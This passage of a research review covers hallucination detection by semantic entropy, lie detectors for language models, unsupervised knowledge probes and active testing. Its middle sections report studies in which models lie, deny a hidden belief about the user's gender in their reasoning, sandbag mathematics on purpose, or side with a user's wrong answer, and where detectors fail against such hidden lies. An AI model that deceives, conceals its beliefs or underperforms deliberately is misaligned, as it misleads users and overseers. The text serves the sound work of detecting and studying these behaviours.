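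| Obeso and colleagues | Trivia questions, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Long factual answers, same model | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Long medical answers, a set not used in training | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Li and colleagues | Question answering, range over four models | 0.59–0.66 | 0.74–0.81 |

The amount of training data may explain much of the reversal. The *Nature* study drew 400 training examples from each question set, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled answers in all. The probe in the *Nature* study was perhaps too weak a baseline. An earlier argument for semantic entropy was that trained detectors fail on unfamiliar questions. OpenHalDet cannot test this because its probes were trained and tested on parts of the same datasets. The medical result is relevant to this argument, because the probe had seen no prompts from that set and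 its score did not drop, while the score for semantic entropy fell to 0.60.

Semantic entropy also lost to simpler measures that need no training. In OpenHalDet's question-answering tests, naive entropy beat it with all four models, and so did perplexity, which needs only the probabilities of a single answer. On the trivia questions used by Obeso and colleagues, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities beat semantic entropy with both of their main models, but perplexity did so with only one, and barely (0.812 against 0.810). Grouping answers by meaning should help most when the wording varies a lot. The models in the *Nature* study were prompted for full sentences, whereas many of the OpenHalDet questions need only a short phrase or a multiple-choice letter. OpenHalDet also took five samples instead of ten. Its semantic entropy probe beat semantic entropy itself with three of the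 four models, which is odd for an approximation and may mean that the five-sample scores were noisy. Even so, the lead reported in 2024 evidently depends on the test.

Probes also need access to a model's activations, which companies seldom give to outsiders, and labels that are expensive to produce. The labels in the long-answer study were imperfect, since a human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. The study's best probes caught only about 70% of the false details while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones, which Obeso and colleagues consider too unreliable for production use. Repeated sampling remains one of the few options for users who can see only a model's text.

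There may be a simpler way to check long answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, including the group's, which turns each claim into a question. Another method regenerates the whole answer a few times and checks whether each new version supports the claim. It did as well as the more complicated methods, or better.

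OATML has continued to work on long answers. In *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, Li, Channing and colleagues (2026) use a detector while the model is still writing. If a segment looks like a hallucination, the system rejects it and samples another, so that later sentences do not build on an early error. The detector uses a version of semantic uncertainty modified for long text. The system substantially reduced hallucinations on standard tests without making the answers less informative, though it will probably still accept a false claim that the model repeats every time. Gal is an author, but Kuhn, Farquhar and Kossen are not, so work on the method has continued without the students who developed it.

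### Medicine, abstention and OpenAI's explanation

Researchers outside Oxford have applied semantic entropy to practical problems. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer each question about a medical image 15 times, and used the discrete variant to filter out questions that drew conflicting answers. A medical student judged whether answers were correct and passed doubtful cases to two senior radiologists. The discrete variant suits this work because the researchers could access the models only through a commercial service. Bouchard and his co-authors at the American health company CVS Health include semantic entropy in uqlm, a free software toolkit. This makes the method easy to adopt but doesn't show how many people use it.

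Semantic entropy can also be used in training. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) uses it to choose questions that a model should learn to decline. The developers do not need to know the right answers, because the method selects questions where the model's own answers disagree with each other. It would therefore miss a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way.

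*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI paper by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, offers a different account of the problem. It argues that the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model gets for admitting it doesn't know. Developers who select models by such scores will end up with models that guess. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and the model does better to abstain unless it is more than 50% sure.

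The argument about scoring explains why models guess, and semantic entropy is a way to detect when they do, so the two are compatible. A developer could change the scoring and still need some measure of uncertainty to decide which questions a model should decline. But the argument does not depend on semantic entropy or any other method from Gal's group.

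## Experiments on detecting lies and on testing models

Semantic entropy misses a lie that a model repeats every time, even if the model could answer correctly. A lie can also look like a guess, because a model told to lie about where the Eiffel Tower is may name a different wrong city each time. Since uncertainty alone may not reveal a lie, *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looked at how a model behaves after a lie. Mindermann, Brauner and Gal were among the paper's eight authors, and Brauner shared senior authorship with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans.

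### Catching a lie with unrelated questions

The researchers counted a false answer as a lie only if the model gave the right answer when asked normally. They used more than 20,000 questions about general knowledge, mathematics, translation and the model itself.

They produced the lies in several ways. Some prompts told the model to lie, and others had it first think the lie through in private, which made it lie more often. They also trained GPT-3 and two LLaMA models on dialogues in which "Assistant 1" always tells the truth and "Assistant 2" always lies. They wrote 52 role-plays that give the model a reason to lie but no instruction to lie. In one of these, GPT-3.5 played a pet-shop salesperson with a sales quota and praised the "robust health" of a breed prone to illness.

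The detector then works as follows:

1. Take the conversation up to the suspected lie.
2. Add one yes/no question from a fixed list of 48 and record the model's answer.
3. Reset the conversation to the suspected lie and repeat with the next question.
4. Feed the 48 answers into a logistic regression, which gives each answer a weight and returns the probability that the statement was a lie.

Half of the questions concern lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?" Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 have no clear answer, and some are in an invented language. None of the questions depends on the suspected lie, so the user does not need to know the truth about it. Asking "Did you just lie?" was useless because GPT-3.5 never admitted lying.

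Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted the regression to lies and truthful answers from GPT-3.5 alone, using 70% of a balanced set of 2,560. They then applied it unchanged to other cases:

| Lies | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, topics absent from training | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94–1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
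| Nine versions of LLaMA trained to lie | 0.75–1.00 for eight, 0.46 for one |
| GPT-3.5 in role-plays with a motive to lie | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer the user suggests | 0.42 |

The last result is worse than guessing. It rose to 0.74 when they replaced the yes/no answers with the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer. This version did better in nearly all the experiments, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

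The detector seems to measure a model's readiness to lie as much as a lie already told. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying, which suggests it does more than check facts. Its score closely followed the chance that the model would lie in its next answers (correlations of 0.84 to 0.96), and it could raise a false alarm when a prompt told the model to lie but the model had not yet done so.

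Some of the same people worked on this detector and on the group's uncertainty research, but the detector is not based on that research. It does not need a distribution over weights or compute entropy. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the first semantic entropy paper only as one of several approaches to hallucination that could be adapted to detect lies.

Many readers found the results astonishing. Brauner, who wrote most of the paper, replied in a forum post, *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising* (2023). The strongest pattern was that models that had just lied were more likely to call lying morally acceptable, and he would have expected some signal of this kind. On one dataset, lying models usually said that their previous statement was accurate, but they did so less often than honest models (73% of the time, compared with 95%). Brauner was surprised by how widely the detector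 worked, and that the questions without a clear answer worked at all. He suggested that a model might treat "no" as the correct reply to nonsense and that a lying model gives the incorrect one, but this did not obviously explain the results for random choices or the invented language.

### Lie detectors in 2026

The lies in the 2023 experiments were mostly crude. A safety evaluator would worry more about a capable model that has acquired an aim in training and conceals it. Researchers train models to lie so they can study such cases, but Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) questioned in *Did you lie?* whether these models are really lying. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of existing models and found limited evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be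 hiding.

The three researchers work at AISI, where Gal is research director, but he is not an author. They trained 13 models from two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One treats every user as a woman. When it translates a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine "je suis allée". If the user asks directly whether it knows their gender, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then denies it in its answer.

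Cooney and colleagues discarded cases where the reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. The models had learned from examples of such reasoning and might only have been repeating it, so the researchers also tried tasks unlike those in training. Among the models with a belief about gender, the older Qwen acted on it in 60% of cases and the newer in 78%. Models trained to deliberately do badly on mathematics problems in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

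They tested four detectors, one of which works by asking unrelated questions. For that one, they used 50 questions and the version based on probabilities, and trained it separately for each model. Two others were probes. The Apollo probe reads activations from the suspected answer, while the new Did-You-Lie probe reads them as the model answers a question about whether it lied. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is guessing.

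| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Part of the drop in balanced accuracy may come from the threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary answers. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and by that measure unrelated questions still carried a little information. Pacchiardi and colleagues had already warned that a suitable threshold could vary between settings.

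With unrelated questions, the detector was also near chance when Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen models written instructions to hide the user's gender, so training the lie into the model was not the main problem. One possible reason is that the 2023 models trained to lie did so about everything, so lying could affect their answers to unrelated questions, while the AISI models hide one thing and are otherwise honest. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 detector also caught GPT-3.5 when it lied about a single topic.

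The fourth detector, a separate language model that read the suspect's reasoning as well as its answer, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score overstates its ability, since the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies as the models became more capable. But Cooney and colleagues concluded that none of the detectors can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though a weak detector could still help an auditor who has other evidence.

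The unrelated-questions method again performed poorly in a July 2026 contest. Nine independent teams prepared the datasets, according to the contest's website, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). EleutherAI, a research group that took part, reported that the organizers' version of the method averaged an AUROC of 0.57 over three model families and two validation sets. EleutherAI's detector reached 0.93 without looking inside the suspect model, and a rival team, SAIN, reached about 0.95 on the last day. The final ranking depended on results from a hidden test set, which were not yet out.

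EleutherAI's detector has a smaller language model answer the user's question from its own knowledge, list the claims in the suspect model's reply and judge whether the reply is deceptive. This works well when the lie is a false statement of fact. To test how much the judge relies on its own knowledge, EleutherAI collected 120 trivia questions, half of which the suspect could answer, and paired each with the same reply, which claimed not to know the answer. The identical replies gave no clue about which were lies, yet three judges reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, probably by using what they could answer themselves as a guide to what the suspect could answer. Such a judge may fail when the suspect knows more than it does, which matters most with a very capable model.

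Training on known lies doesn't solve the problem either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma models to classify transcripts as lies or truths. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. This weakens the hope from 2023 that a detector trained on simple lies would catch subtler ones. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone, so prompting, which failed completely with GPT-3.5, may be worth trying again, though it is least likely to help with a model trained to deny what it is hiding.

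### Searching for a model's knowledge without labels

Checking what a model believes was already a problem in 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which was meant to find a model's knowledge in its activations without anyone labelling the true answers. It pairs each question with the answers "yes" and "no" and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. The two probabilities should add up to one and should not both be near 0.5. For each pair, the probe's loss is:

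loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

A probe that tracks the truth can give 1 to the right version and 0 to the other, for a loss of zero. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe for any other two-way feature can also have a loss of zero. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana" and half with "shed". A probe could give "yes" a 1 and "no" a 0 after "banana", and the reverse after "shed". The loss would then be 0² + 0² = 0 for every question, whatever the true answers are.

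The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so the researchers tested whether it does. They added "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews and fed them to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels fell to 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes learned to tell "banana" from "shed" perfectly instead. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. An ordinary probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments.

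Alice is the more serious problem for future methods. A language model probably represents what many different people believe, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so requiring more consistency may not separate the two. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that labels have their own problem, because they record what people think the model knows. Later lie-detection studies used labels and ran into this problem. Hopkins and colleagues, for example, changed about a quarter of their labels after a second check.

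Farquhar and Zac Kenton connect this paper to OATML, but it came from Google and Gal is not an author. Like the lie detector, it uses none of the group's uncertainty methods.

### Testing a model with fewer labels

Active testing, by contrast, descends directly from the group's work on uncertainty. Active learning saves labels in training but leaves the evaluator to label a large test set. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, applied the same idea to the test set:

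1. Build a second model, called a surrogate, that gives probabilities for the right answer to each test case.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how large the tested model's error is likely to be on each case.
3. Draw a case at random, with a higher probability for cases where the expected error is larger, and have someone label it.
4. Give the result a weight that corrects for the uneven draw, and repeat.

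Without the weights, the evaluator would pick too many hard cases and make the model look worse than it is. Farquhar, Gal and Tom Rainforth had worked out the correction for active learning. If the evaluator will label M of N cases, and draw number m picks a case that had probability q, its weight is:

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

When 100 cases are equally likely to be drawn, each has a probability of 0.01. Suppose the surrogate raises one case's probability to 0.05 and the evaluator draws that case. If this is the only label, its weight is 1/(100 × 0.05) = 0.2, because the case was five times as likely to be drawn as it would have been with equal probabilities. If the evaluator plans to label ten cases, the first draw has a weight of 0.27 instead, because the formula accounts for never labelling the same case twice.

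Suppose the tested model fails ten of the 100 cases, so its true error rate is 10%. The surrogate flags exactly those ten as likely failures and gives each a 0.05 probability of being drawn, leaving the other 90 to share the remaining 0.5. A single draw then finds a failure half the time, so an unweighted estimate would average 50%. With the weight, each failure counts as 0.2, so the average is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%. The estimate also varies less, because a single weighted draw gives either 0% or 20%, while a draw with equal probabilities gives either 0% or 100%.

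On two standard image collections, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing for an equally precise result, and on a harder collection it needed about half as many. BALD was a worse way to choose the test cases than even simple entropy. It ignores aleatoric uncertainty, such as the uncertainty caused by a blurred image, but a blurred image that the model gets wrong still counts towards its error rate.

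The tested model's own uncertainty could also be a poor guide. When an ordinary network was trained on only 250 images of clothing, choosing cases by its entropy did worse than choosing at random. The best surrogate was a quite different kind of model from the one being tested, probably because it made different mistakes. If a surrogate wrongly rates a case as safe, the evaluator will seldom draw that case but will give it a very large weight when it is drawn. Kossen and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability of drawing each case.

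### Active testing for language models

The original method retrained the surrogate as new labels came in, which would take far too much computation with a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labelled examples into a language model's prompt and used that model as the surrogate without retraining it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to choose test cases for a model with 70 billion. In one version, the evaluator can choose the cases before running the large model. Each case is scored by the entropy of the surrogate's prediction, which the group had used for years to measure uncertainty.

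On four text-classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels, active testing typically reduced the squared error of the estimate by 32% compared with random testing. Random testing would need about 50% more labels to match this. A fifth task, the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, was harder, but active testing still beat random testing in most settings. Berrada and colleagues also devised a way to estimate the error from a single run, since a real evaluator can't compare a hundred runs with the truth. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

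The method did badly in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate chose film reviews for testing a model of the same size, because some reviews in the dataset had wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model appeared to do worst, 75% were mislabeled. A strong surrogate is confident about such a review and gives it a low probability of being drawn. If the evaluator draws it anyway, the wrong label makes a correct answer look like a serious error, and the large weight given to unlikely draws magnifies that error. The smaller surrogate did not have this problem, probably because it was less confident.

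These experiments used Llama 2 and a small Gemma model, on tasks with a short list of possible answers. In many safety tests, the model writes freely or carries out a long task, which makes it harder for a surrogate to assign probabilities to every possible result. Berrada and colleagues name no outside evaluator that uses active testing. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to generative tasks with a method that needs no training.
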